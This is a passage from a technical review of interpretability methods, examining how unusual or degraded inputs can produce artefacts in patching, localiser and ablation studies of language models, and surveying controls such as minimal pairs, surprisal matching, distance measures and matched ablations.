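Later studies have avoided noise in other kinds of model. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) studies models that take both images and text, and replaces a picture with a related one, such as a face with an opposing emotion, instead of adding noise to it. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, cites Zhang and Nanda as a reason to avoid patching with zeros or noise, and patches with averages or with activations from related symbols instead. Both papers follow the recommendation, but neither tests the explanation behind it.

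*Where To Look?* (2026) comes closer to a test, tracing causes in the image encoders of several vision-language models after two kinds of corruption, blur and the noise used in diffusion models. For most models, the correlation between causal importance and spatial relevance was close to zero under both. In DeepSeek-VL it was 0.053 with noise and 0.052 with blur, though in LLaVA-NeXT it changed from 0.042 to −0.022. As with the different controls for the brain localiser, agreement between two degraded inputs can't rule out a shared artefact.

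Validation on fresh examples has a similar limit. The study of expert-aware tracing selects layers on one set of facts and tests them on another, which guards against chance findings. But both sets of prompts receive the same noise, so an artefact of the noise would replicate as reliably as a real effect.

Replacement doesn't remove every risk either, because patching combines activations from two different inputs. Each may be normal by itself while the combination is one that no input would produce. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, cites a 2025 paper, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, which reports that some large patching effects come from circuits the model never uses on normal inputs. The library therefore measures how far a patched activation a lies from those of ordinary runs:

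D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the ordinary activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. By default the library flags any activation with D above 2. If this distance isn't rescaled, the threshold is far too strict. For normally distributed activations with d coordinates, the mean of D² is d, so an ordinary activation with 64 coordinates has a D of about 8. Researchers would then need to base the threshold on the distances of unpatched activations.

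### Minimal pairs across 46 tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used minimal pairs on a much larger scale to test whether language models use separate neurons for abilities that depend on separate networks in the human brain. Their 46 tasks cover language (eight), formal reasoning (20), physical reasoning (nine) and social reasoning (nine). In every pair, a small edit changes the right answer. For example, a subject goes from singular to plural, "132 − 129" becomes "130 − 129", or a person loses a competition instead of winning it.

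They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Patching over a million neurons one at a time would be very slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once:

scoreᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of neuron i inside a feed-forward block, and the derivative measures how much L, the preference for the right answer, changes when zᵢ changes. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two inputs and also influences the answer. The two inputs always had the same number of tokens.

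For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. The overlap between two tasks, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Since the sets are equal in size, two tasks share about 23% of their selected neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. Random sets of this size would share about 0.1%, so the domains are far from completely separate.

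The team then tested the neurons causally. They took the neurons selected for one task, ran the model on a second task, and gave those neurons the values they would have had on the second task's alternative input. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The difference was clear in language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning. In social reasoning, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

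The intervention itself produces part of this contrast. "132 − 129" and "130 − 129" have the same form, so neurons that process grammar should have nearly the same values for both. Exchanging those values changes almost nothing, even if the model needs the neurons to read the problem. Zero and mean ablation don't have this weakness, although they can produce abnormal activations. Han and colleagues tried both ablations on Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks in the same domain and in other domains.

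| Neurons from | Alternative values: same / other | Mean: same / other | Zero: same / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The pattern is the same under all three methods, but the losses within a domain are much smaller under mean and zero ablation. Han and colleagues explain that alternative values push the model towards a wrong answer, while the other methods only withhold information. The large drops therefore don't measure how much the model depends on the neurons. Zeroing the language neurons lowered scores in other domains by 0.7 points, which is the most useful figure for the language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues' localiser found units whose removal damaged almost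 everything. Han and colleagues' neurons are more selective, though they are far fewer and lie inside the feed-forward blocks, not in the residual stream.

Well-formed inputs can still be confounded. Tasks in one domain share vocabulary and prompt templates, which might be why their neurons overlap. As a control, the team ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which passed the language tasks but failed most of the reasoning ones. Its neurons separated language from the rest but didn't separate the types of reasoning, so the pairs and the method don't automatically produce all the domains. However, GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both members of a reasoning pair, so the method had little to detect. A larger model might still group tasks partly by subject matter.

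Han and colleagues also compared prompts directly. Grouping tasks by neuron overlap recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grouping them by the meaning of their prompts, using a sentence-embedding model, scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the team controlled for this similarity in meaning, but less strongly than when they controlled for simpler measures of shared words. Subject matter may therefore explain part of the overlap, though apparently not all of it.

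### Grammatical against ungrammatical sentences

Kryvosheieva and colleagues contrasted grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. These are a less strict kind of minimal pair because an ungrammatical sentence such as "The keys is" is a mildly degraded stimulus, whereas "The key is" and "The keys are" are both ordinary.

Some of the results suggest that the selected units do respond to grammar. Two of the tests of agreement between determiners and nouns create the same mismatch, one by changing the noun ("this boys") and the other by changing the determiner ("these boy"). The two tests had 86% of their selected units in common, so the units can't simply be responding to one altered word.

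To test whether agreement units also respond to other oddities, the team replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency. This could make the meaning odd but introduced no grammatical error. The units this contrast selected overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. Units for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, and the team concludes that the units mainly capture syntax. Yet agreement units overlapped with units for other grammatical phenomena by only 6% to 8%, less than with the units for odd word choices. Some agreement units may therefore respond to any unexpected noun or verb, which would be a small effect of strangeness.

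The ablation evidence is also weaker than it first appears. When the team replaced activations with a mean instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for selected units and 5.8 for random ones, a gap of about two points, compared with six under zeroing. The team also used a single mean, averaged over all units in all layers, for every selected unit instead of giving each unit its own. That mean was almost zero in five of the seven models, so a unit with a large, steady activation lost its constant value just as it would under zeroing. The damage under mean ablation is therefore not evidence against the outlier account.

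### What minimal pairs leave out

A minimal pair isolates one distinction rather than a whole level of structure. Suppose a unit has a value of 5 for any well-formed sentence and 2 for a list of non-words. It will have the same value for "The key" and "The keys", so patching between them will never reveal it. Patching will reveal a unit that marks plurals, even though that unit's role is much narrower. Comparing the two sentences cancels out their shared distance from the training data, but it also cancels out the features they share, which include most of what "syntax" means.

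Using many pairs helps only in part. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no unit common to all 67 phenomena, and Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between formal circuits. Both results could mean that models have no general mechanism for syntax. Hanna and colleagues' result could also mean that such a mechanism exists but is equally active for both members of every pair. This second explanation is less plausible for Kryvosheieva and colleagues' result, because a general error detector should respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in all 67 phenomena.

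Minimal pairs also limit which inputs can be studied. Patching by position requires both inputs to have the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from several kinds of corruption, but it uses patching only for replaced words and misspellings because dropping words or inserting distractors changes the length. Han and colleagues kept only items for which a model answered both versions correctly, so their method can't locate the source of a model's mistakes.

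A minimal pair can still include unfamiliar material if both members contain it. Han et al. and Hanna et al. both include a task with invented words, such as "First, there was one trult. Now there are two", where the right continuation is "trults". The other member of the pair begins with two and ends with one. "Trult" is equally unfamiliar in both, so a reaction to the word itself largely cancels, leaving only the distinction between singular and plural.

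Some questions cannot be tested with a minimal pair. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" differ in who chased whom, but both have word order. To find out what a network does without word order, a researcher has to give it text that has none, and such text is bound to be unusual.

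## Checks on the stimuli and the measurements

If a study has to use unusual controls, researchers can still find out how much their unusualness contributes to the measured difference. Several checks need only extra stimuli or a second analysis of the recorded activations, without changing the network. Some reduce the incidental differences (I in the equation for a difference in response), and others estimate the effect of distance from the training data (O). None isolates the functional contrast (F) without further assumptions.

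### Matching token counts and positions

The researcher splits every stimulus with the tokeniser of the model under study, keeps intact and degraded inputs that have equal numbers of tokens, and records from the same token position in both. It also helps to check that the two tokens at that position are of the same kind, such as the end of a word. Matching should remove a difference due to token count but leave both a functional contrast and an OOD artefact, because a matched list of non-words is still meaningless and still unlike the training data.

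The effect of length can be large. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tests several scores meant to detect anomalous texts from Qwen3-0.6B's internal activity. To match lengths, Saghir grouped texts by token count and drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous ones from each group. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous text scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

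| Score | Jailbreak prompts, raw | Jailbreak prompts, matched | Spam, raw | Spam, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion and drift of token vectors | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| Volatility from layer to layer | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.528 | 0.805 |
| Distance from normal texts | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

Length accounted for most of the dispersion score's seemingly strong performance at detecting spam. It had also hidden a real difference in the volatility score, so checking for the effect of length is worthwhile even when the raw difference is small.

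Matching can mislead because it changes which stimuli are compared. In the spam test, matching left only 30% of the usable texts for the distance score. With non-words, it would probably favour strings made of familiar pieces, since these split into fewer tokens, and the matched list would then be less strange than the original. AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided this selection by cutting their inputs instead, which left the word counts unequal.

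The choice of matching method can also change the size of an effect. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, predicted two people's fMRI responses to photographs from image features and from descriptions of the same photographs, and measured how much the image features added to a prediction from text alone. In brain regions that respond to places, the image features added slightly more to a single caption than to a long narrative (by 0.012 and 0.015 in normalised correlation for the two people). But the narratives were four times as long. Joining four captions to match the narratives' length (48.1 tokens against 47.0) reversed the difference to −0.031 and −0.023. Shortening the narratives to caption length instead changed it to −0.121 and −0.116. The second reversal was four or five times as large because joining captions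 also adds repetition, while shortening narratives removes content.

### Separating scrambling from the text pipeline

Software that scrambles a text usually has to take it apart and put it together again, which can alter spaces, punctuation or capital letters. Nadolskis and colleagues used such software to replace the nouns, verbs, adjectives and numerals in each description with others from the same dataset. To find out whether the processing itself mattered, they sent the descriptions through the same steps without replacing any words. This reconstruction control divides the difference in two:

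R(intact) − R(scrambled) = [R(intact) − R(rebuilt)] + [R(rebuilt) − R(scrambled)]

The difference between intact and rebuilt text is a side effect of the pipeline, and the difference between rebuilt and scrambled text is the effect of scrambling, including any OOD artefact. If the pipeline caused the whole difference between intact and scrambled text, rebuilt text would give the same response as scrambled text. Rebuilding the single captions changed the added contribution of the images by at most 0.00012 in the regions for places, faces and bodies, and changed the contrast between captions and narratives by no more than 0.0001.

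The control uses rebuilt captions, so it detects only side effects that occur when no word changes. Scrambling removed repetition as well as meaning, and the control can't detect this because rebuilt captions keep their repetitions. Four captions of one photograph tend to repeat a word such as "man", but the team drew the replacements independently, which spread such words across more texts. The share of four-caption texts that mention a person rose from 44% to 70% after scrambling.

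The same check works for images. A researcher can run a photograph through the phase-scrambling software with its original phases and see whether the network responds as it does to the untouched file. Side effects that depend on the scrambled phases, such as clipping, still need a separate test.

### Excluding sink positions

When a measurement averages over token positions, the researcher can leave out attention sinks and tokens with massive activations. If a difference between intact and degraded stimuli came from the sinks' share of the average, it should disappear. A difference at the other positions should remain, whether it is functional or an OOD artefact.

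Leaving out only the first token, as is usual, may not exclude every attention sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the BOS token with the 16th token of each text. A sink formed at the BOS token's new position, while the sink measure for the first position in Llama-2-7B fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. An input that joins several stimuli, each with its own BOS token, could therefore contain several sinks to exclude. Full stops and line breaks may also be sinks.

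Excluding the first token can also fail in only one condition. Repeating a token makes all positions alike, as *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also reports for Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, so the exclusion would remove the sink from the ordinary text but leave sink-like tokens throughout the repeated text.

Dropping every token whose norm exceeds a threshold would adapt to each text, but it might remove more tokens from one condition than from the other. It also selects data by a quantity that the conditions may affect. Fixing the threshold on separate ordinary text and reporting how many tokens it removes from each condition would show any imbalance. Even a perfect exclusion doesn't undo the sink's effect on later layers, which have already mixed information using attention weights that depended on it.

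### Standardising units

Standardising puts units on a common scale. For each unit, the researcher computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over a reference sample, then replaces every activation x with

z = (x − μ) / σ

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed that a few units can dominate a measure that combines many. In layer 11 of the language model XLNet, a single unit accounted for 99.6% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In the same layer of BERT, removing one unit almost completely changed which tokens looked alike. The dominant units tracked a token's position and whether it was punctuation, both of which can differ between a sentence and its degraded version.

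The problem persists in newer models, though not in all of them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how many directions a model's activations effectively use:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The participation ratio (PR) is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and equals the number of directions if the variance is spread equally among them.

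| Model | Share of variance in the largest unit | PR, raw | PR, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |

The raw activations of Qwen and Llama behave almost as if they had one dimension, so even random directions look strongly related if they are drawn with the activations' covariance. In Qwen, 5% of the comparisons between these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.995, so a real relationship could not have been distinguished from chance. Reblitz-Richardson recommends computing the mean μ and standard deviation σ from tokens in the same format and position, excluding sinks, and treats agreement between the raw and standardised results as a sign that the measure is sound.

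Standardising should shrink a difference between conditions if it comes from a few units with large activations, but not if it is spread over many units. This doesn't show whether the difference is functional, because a real function may depend on a few units and an unusual input may shift thousands. Standardising can also affect some stimuli more than others. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarities from LLaMA2 before and after standardising, and found a rank correlation between them of 0.960 for one set of English sentences but 0.650 for another.

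For the language localiser, dividing by σ changes nothing, because Welch's t already accounts for each unit's spread. Subtracting μ can change the result, because the localiser uses magnitudes. For example, the invented large, steady unit from the discussion of outlier units has means of 20.0 for sentences and 19.5 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the researcher subtracts 20 before taking magnitudes, and the activations are normally distributed, the mean magnitude becomes about 0.80 for sentences and 0.90 for non-words. The unit now appears to prefer non-words, so the localiser drops it. This is useful if the small shift was a reaction to strangeness, but the same step would also discard a unit whose small, steady shift reflected language.

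### Comparing norms and attention between conditions

An audit records the average norm and its spread, the largest activation, and the share of attention going to the attention sink for each condition, layer and position. These figures should differ between intact and degraded inputs if the strangeness of the degraded inputs acts through the mechanisms behind massive activations and attention sinks, but may well be similar if the contrast is purely functional.

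A more direct check is to test whether the length (norm) of the activation vector alone can distinguish the conditions. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained three linear classifiers on activations from seven language models: one on the full vector h, one on its direction h/‖h‖, and one on its norm ‖h‖. For truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, direction alone did about as well as the full vector, while the norm alone did hardly better than chance. All the texts were ordinary. If the norm alone separated sentences from non-words in the same test, that would be a warning sign of an out-of-distribution artefact, since meaningful differences between ordinary texts don't usually show up in the norm.

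A difference in norm would not prove an artefact, because it could have a functional cause. A network may write more into the residual stream when it processes a sentence than when its input contains nothing to combine. Equal norms don't rule out an artefact either, because strange input can change a vector's direction without changing its length.

Norms and attention should be checked separately because one can change without the other. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) studied versions of GPT-2 without normalisation layers. In the medium-sized version, the first token's norm is about the same as the others', yet attention heads can apparently still give that token some extra attention. Thresholds don't transfer well between models. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms vary much more from text to text in Gemma than in most Llama and Qwen models, so an increase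 that would be unusual in Llama may be common in Gemma.

An audit that finds no difference is informative only if the measure could have found one. Reblitz-Richardson ran into this problem when testing whether directions in OLMo-3 lay within a set of directions related to moral content. At the token just before the model's reply, even directions known to belong to the set scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions reached 0.557. A low score at that position was therefore uninformative. A norm audit could be tested similarly by running it on inputs known to change norms in the audited model, such as long runs of a repeated word.

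### Measuring distance from natural activations

Instead of judging by eye how strange a stimulus is, a researcher can measure how far its activations lie from those of natural text. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which the *reward-lens* library applies to patched activations:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of activations from natural text. Σ describes how much each unit varies and how units vary together. Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An input that raises both by 1 has a distance of 1.03. An input that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1 has a distance of 4.47 because natural text hardly ever produces that combination, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

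*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) gives a procedure that transfers easily. It computes the mean μ and covariance Σ for each layer from a trusted set of inputs, then measures the distance of new inputs. Estimating the full covariance of 4,096 units takes more than 4,096 texts, and preferably many more. With fewer texts, Σ has no inverse. Researchers can then keep only the main principal directions, as one version of the procedure does, or add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, as Saghir did. The baseline should come from natural texts that were not used to estimate μ and Σ, because those that were will look too close.

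An out-of-distribution artefact is less likely if the degraded stimuli are no further from the training distribution than held-out natural texts are. If they are further away, an artefact is possible, and the researcher can look for intact but unusual texts at the same distance. The response to these texts should fall to the level of the degraded stimuli under the artefact account and stay high under the functional account.

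The Mahalanobis distance can be small even when an image is unlike the training data. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many image classifiers the distance depends heavily on the norm of the final features, whether or not the image is familiar. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the distance failed to flag 58.2% of unfamiliar images in one strong classifier and 31.3% in another of similar accuracy. Plain black or single-colour images often go undetected because they produce small activations, so a blurred or blank control image might appear close to the training data. To correct this, Müller and Hein scale every feature vector to length 1 before estimating μ and Σ, which made the distance more reliable across 44 models.

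Another problem arises when the degraded inputs resemble one another. For any group of inputs, the average squared distance has two parts, which Saghir writes as

average of D² = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C)

where ν is the group's centre, C is its covariance, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part measures how far the group's centre is from natural text, and the second how spread out the group is. Take a single unit with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for natural text. The average squared distance of natural texts is 1. A set of scrambled texts with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an average of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so it seems closer to natural text than natural text itself.

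Saghir found this pattern with hateful and ordinary tweets. After length matching, a classifier trained on nine measures of the model's activity distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.644, but distance from the ordinary tweets gave 0.444, which is worse than chance. The hateful tweets had a more distant centre but were less spread out. When Saghir increased their spread to match that of the ordinary tweets, the AUROC rose to 0.545. Language models' training data includes hateful tweets, so this example is more about how distance is calculated than about unfamiliar input. Reporting the centre and the spread separately would reveal the same problem in a set of scrambled sentences.

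Averaging over tokens can also hide a difference, because ordinary and unusual sequences can have the same mean vector, as *AP-OOD* (2026) points out. Shuffling the tokens of a sentence is an extreme case, because it leaves the average of the initial token vectors unchanged. Measuring the distance at individual positions avoids this problem.

Distance at the layer of interest partly reflects the function under study. If a layer represents sentence structure, removing the structure will change its activations, perhaps to values that natural text never produces. Distance at an earlier layer is less affected by this problem but may not reflect how unusual a shuffled sentence is.

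### Matching or regressing out surprisal

Surprisal is easier to compute than distance, since any language model provides it. The researcher can choose intact and degraded texts with a similar average surprisal per token, S, or measure S for all texts and fit a regression:

R = a + b × structure + c × S + error

Here structure is 1 for intact texts and 0 for degraded ones. If the difference is only a response to unpredictable text, b should be close to zero. If the difference is functional and separate from predictability, b should be close to the original difference.

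The unit of measurement affects the result. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) notes that researchers who use large pretrained models inherit the models' tokens, which often aren't the units the researchers want to study. Suppose a non-word splits into three tokens with surprisals of 12, 6 and 3, while an ordinary word is a single token with a surprisal of 7. Both average 7 per token, but the non-word's total surprisal is 21. Texts matched on surprisal per token may therefore differ greatly in surprisal per word.

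Regression also needs the two conditions to overlap in surprisal. If sentences have average surprisals between 3 and 5 and scrambled sentences between 7 and 9, responses to the two can't be compared at the same surprisal. The estimate of b then depends entirely on the assumption that the response changes linearly with surprisal between the two ranges.

### Equal losses of prediction

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to match the loss of predictability across two comparisons rather than remove it. They used three small GPT-2 models to predict the fMRI responses of eight people who had read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Scrambling each stretch of 20 words made the models worse at predicting both the next word and the brain responses. Because the individual words were unchanged, the loss in brain prediction had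 to come from poorer next-word prediction or from something else that depends on several words together.

To separate these, they made a second version of each model by fine-tuning it on other parts of the chapter. They chose the point in fine-tuning at which scrambling lowered next-word prediction by as much as it did in the original model. The two losses should then cancel:

Δ(tuned) − Δ(original) ≈ M(tuned) − M(original)

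Here Δ is the loss in brain prediction caused by scrambling, and M is the part of Δ that doesn't come from next-word prediction. If next-word prediction explained the whole loss, M would be zero. M was positive for all three models in two language regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus.

The statistical support is weak. The difference in the inferior frontal gyrus had a p-value of 0.027, which was no longer significant after correction for testing eight regions. The correction requires a p-value below 0.00625 for the strongest result. With eight people, even a one-sided signed-rank test gets below that only if all eight show a difference in the expected direction, so the study had little chance of a significant result.

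The cancellation also depends on how one measures prediction. Merlin and Toneva matched the losses in cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal, because they could not match them in perplexity. Raising cross-entropy from 3 to 4 raises perplexity by about 35, while raising it from 4 to 5 raises perplexity by about 94. The two losses therefore cancel only if brain prediction falls linearly as cross-entropy rises. The correlation between brain prediction and cross-entropy was 0.61, so a straight line accounts for about 37% of the variation.

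Scrambling can reduce prediction equally in two models without moving their inputs equally far from the training data. Fine-tuning makes the intact chapter more familiar, so scrambling may move the tuned model's input a different distance. The design also subtracts M in one model from M in the other, so it estimates how much fine-tuning changed the contribution of word combinations. The result would be zero if that contribution were equal in both models, even if it were large.

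### Why full matching can erase the effect

Controlling for surprisal has a more basic limit that better statistics can't remove. Syntax helps a reader or a model predict the next word. After "the dogs in the park", for example, a plural verb is much more likely than a singular one. Removing the syntax makes the text less predictable, so some of the increase in surprisal results from the loss the researcher wants to study.

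*Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) relies on this connection. The study reorders the words of several languages to varying degrees, then trains and tests a language model on each version. Reordering barely changes the text's overall entropy, so the paper treats any increase in surprisal as a measure of the model's sensitivity to word order. This is much the same quantity that researchers remove as a nuisance variable when they regress out surprisal.

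Suppose that scrambling raises average surprisal from 4 to 7 and lowers a unit's response from 10 to 7. Within each condition, the response also falls by 1 whenever surprisal rises by 1. The regression then gives b = 0. The unit may become less active whenever a text is unexpected, which would be an artefact. But it might equally track how well the syntax constrains the next word, and respond less as those constraints disappear. The regression gives b = 0 in both cases, so this result doesn't show that the contrast was spurious.

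Matching by selection has a similar effect, because the matched sets are no longer typical of sentences or of word lists. A researcher has to choose very odd sentences to match the unpredictability of scrambled text, or memorised sequences such as the days of the week to get word lists as predictable as sentences.

A less drastic approach is to control only for sources of surprisal that don't depend on the missing level, such as word frequency. Word frequency matters when the two conditions contain different words, and controlling for it doesn't remove the effect of word order. The researcher can also estimate c from intact sentences alone. If the response to those sentences falls by 0.05 for each extra unit of surprisal, and scrambling adds 3 units, ordinary unpredictability would account for 0.15 of an observed drop of 0.50, leaving 0.35. That 0.35 may still be too low, because syntax also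 affects surprisal in intact sentences, and it depends on the same slope holding for text far outside the range of the intact sentences.

### Removing one level in several ways

Random shuffling, reversal, alphabetical sorting and shuffling within short chunks all disrupt word order. Each has its own side effects, so a functional contrast should appear with all four, and an incidental effect with only some. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) suggests that choosing the conditions needs at least as much care as choosing the statistic. Its three similarity measures ranked 27 representations similarly, but changing which conditions were compared shifted the main result by more than the size of the result itself.

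As with the controls for the brain localiser, agreement between methods alone can't rule out an OOD artefact. The comparison is more useful if the methods produce stimuli at different distances from natural text. Suppose three ways of removing word order produce text at distances of 1, 2 and 4, and lower a unit's response by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Distance from natural text | Drop in response | Predicted by 0.1 + 0.2 × distance |
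|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The line gives a drop of 0.1 at a distance of zero, which distance doesn't explain. A purely functional contrast would give the same drop at every distance, and a pure artefact would give a line through zero. Real data would be noisier, and the result depends on a distance measure with the faults described above. The methods must also remove word order to the same extent. Shuffling within chunks keeps some order and probably stays closer to natural text, so either could explain a smaller response to it. The ungrammatical sentences that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used have the same problem, because each breaks only one rule.

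### Crossing structure with familiarity

A two-by-two design can vary familiarity instead of trying to hold it constant. Its factors, unlike those in the brain localiser's design, are structure (sentence or word list) and familiarity (usual or unusual form). Shopping lists are usual lists, since they have no sentence structure but appear often in training data. A sentence with a slash between every two words is an unusual sentence. The responses in this table are invented for illustration.

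| | Usual form | Unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Word list | 0.9 | 0.5 (shuffled sentence) |

The plain contrast between a usual sentence and a shuffled one is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a localiser would attribute all of it to structure. The other two cells make it possible to divide it:

structure = ½[(1.0 − 0.9) + (0.6 − 0.5)] = 0.1

familiarity = ½[(1.0 − 0.6) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.4

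Only a fifth of the plain contrast comes from structure. If the contrast were purely functional, the unusual sentence would score 1.0 and the shopping list 0.5, which gives 0.5 for structure and zero for familiarity. A pure artefact would give 0.5 for the unusual sentence and 1.0 for the list. A researcher could select units by ranking them on the size of their structure effect relative to its uncertainty.

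The two effects add up only because structure makes the same difference in both columns. If the list scored 0.5 in its usual form too, structure would account for 0.5 among usual texts but only 0.1 among unusual ones. The average of 0.3 would describe neither group, so the researcher should report both figures. An unusual form might also prevent the network from recognising the sentence structure. The response to the unusual sentence would then fall for a functional reason, but the researcher would wrongly attribute the fall to familiarity.

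The remaining 0.1 can't be confidently attributed to structure either, because a shuffled sentence may be somewhat stranger than a sentence with slashes, and a shopping list somewhat less common than an ordinary sentence. Measuring the distance of all four kinds of text would show whether each pair is reasonably matched. Replacing the shuffled sentence with a shopping list that contains slashes would make both unusual texts odd in the same way. Shopping lists also consist mostly of nouns from one category and often contain commas or line breaks, unlike sentences, so the researcher needs several kinds of ordinary list.

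This design mostly avoids the problem with surprisal. The next item on a shopping list is harder to predict than the next word of many sentences, even though both kinds of text are common in training data. The design doesn't require lists and sentences to be equally predictable, so the structure effect still includes whatever syntax contributes to prediction.

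## Checks that alter or retrain the network

A researcher has to change the network, not just improve the stimuli, to find out whether the network depends on the units that a localiser selects, or whether its reaction to odd text would fade if the text became familiar.

### Ablation with matched controls

Removing selected units often does more damage than removing random ones, but random units are a weak control because they include few outlier units. A matched control pairs each selected unit with another from the same layer that has a similar mean magnitude and standard deviation on ordinary text but a t close to zero. Matching on both magnitude and standard deviation matters because the outlier units most at risk of selection are large and nearly constant. The researcher removes each set in the same way and tests the network on several unrelated abilities.

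If the selected units process language, removing them should do more damage than removing the matched units, and mainly to language. If the localiser instead picked them for their steadiness, removing either set should do about the same damage, and it should affect every ability.

Some studies use a control that matches only the number of units disabled. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of the total, that seemed to encode grammatical categories such as noun or verb. Disabling them changed the category of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases, while disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in about 3.6%. The control rules out an effect of layer but not of magnitude. The measure also cannot separate a loss of grammar from a general breakdown, since a model that produces gibberish will change the category too.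 Hanna and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier study of a "core linguistic region" in a model's weights, which did not check whether zeroing those weights harmed language selectively.

Selectivity is hard to test in language models because most benchmark questions are written in words, so a model would need its language network to answer them even if that network handled only language. Better comparison tasks use few words, such as completing an equation, continuing a line of code or copying a random string of tokens. Scoring also affects the results. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the candidate answers, whereas Jamaa and colleagues had the models write their answers. A damaged model that can no longer write an answer in the required form fails every test that requires written answers, whatever else it can still do.

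Raw losses in accuracy are also misleading when tasks have different starting points. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance performance that the network loses:

damage = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

If accuracy on a language task falls from 80% to 60% and chance is 50%, the damage is 20/30, or 67% of the above-chance accuracy. If accuracy on arithmetic falls from 40% to 30% and chance is 25%, the damage is 10/15, also 67%. The units would seem to matter more for language if we compared only the raw losses of 20 and 10 points.

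There may not be enough unselected outlier units to match the selected ones. Suppose Gemma-2B had three outlier units in each of its 18 layers, 54 in all, and the localiser selected 46 units, 40 of them outliers. Only 14 outliers would remain as matches for those 40. The researcher should then report how many selected units have no match, because those are the units in dispute.

Another control is to remove the units at the opposite end of the localiser's ranking, which most reliably prefer non-words. If the localiser mainly finds nearly constant outliers, which can rank at either end, this should do about as much damage as removing the units that prefer sentences. Jamaa and colleagues used this kind of control for arithmetic and false beliefs. They also suggest keeping only units selected by two different contrasts for the same ability, for example by adding 48 stories about pain and 48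 versions without it. This would remove many units selected by chance, but not a nearly constant outlier that shifts slightly in both contrasts.

Even a good ablation result can be ambiguous, because general damage can come from losing a real function that every task needs, and a lack of damage can come from self-repair, in which other components compensate for the missing ones. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses self-repair to explain one of its ablation results. Ablation is still needed when units are selected reliably. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently the localiser selected units for a grammatical phenomenon and how much damage removing them caused.

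### Suppressing massive activations and sinks

A researcher can also suppress the massive activations or attention sinks through which a strange input may act, instead of removing the selected units, and then repeat the contrast. The difference between intact and degraded stimuli should shrink if these activations or sinks carry it, but should remain if it is functional.

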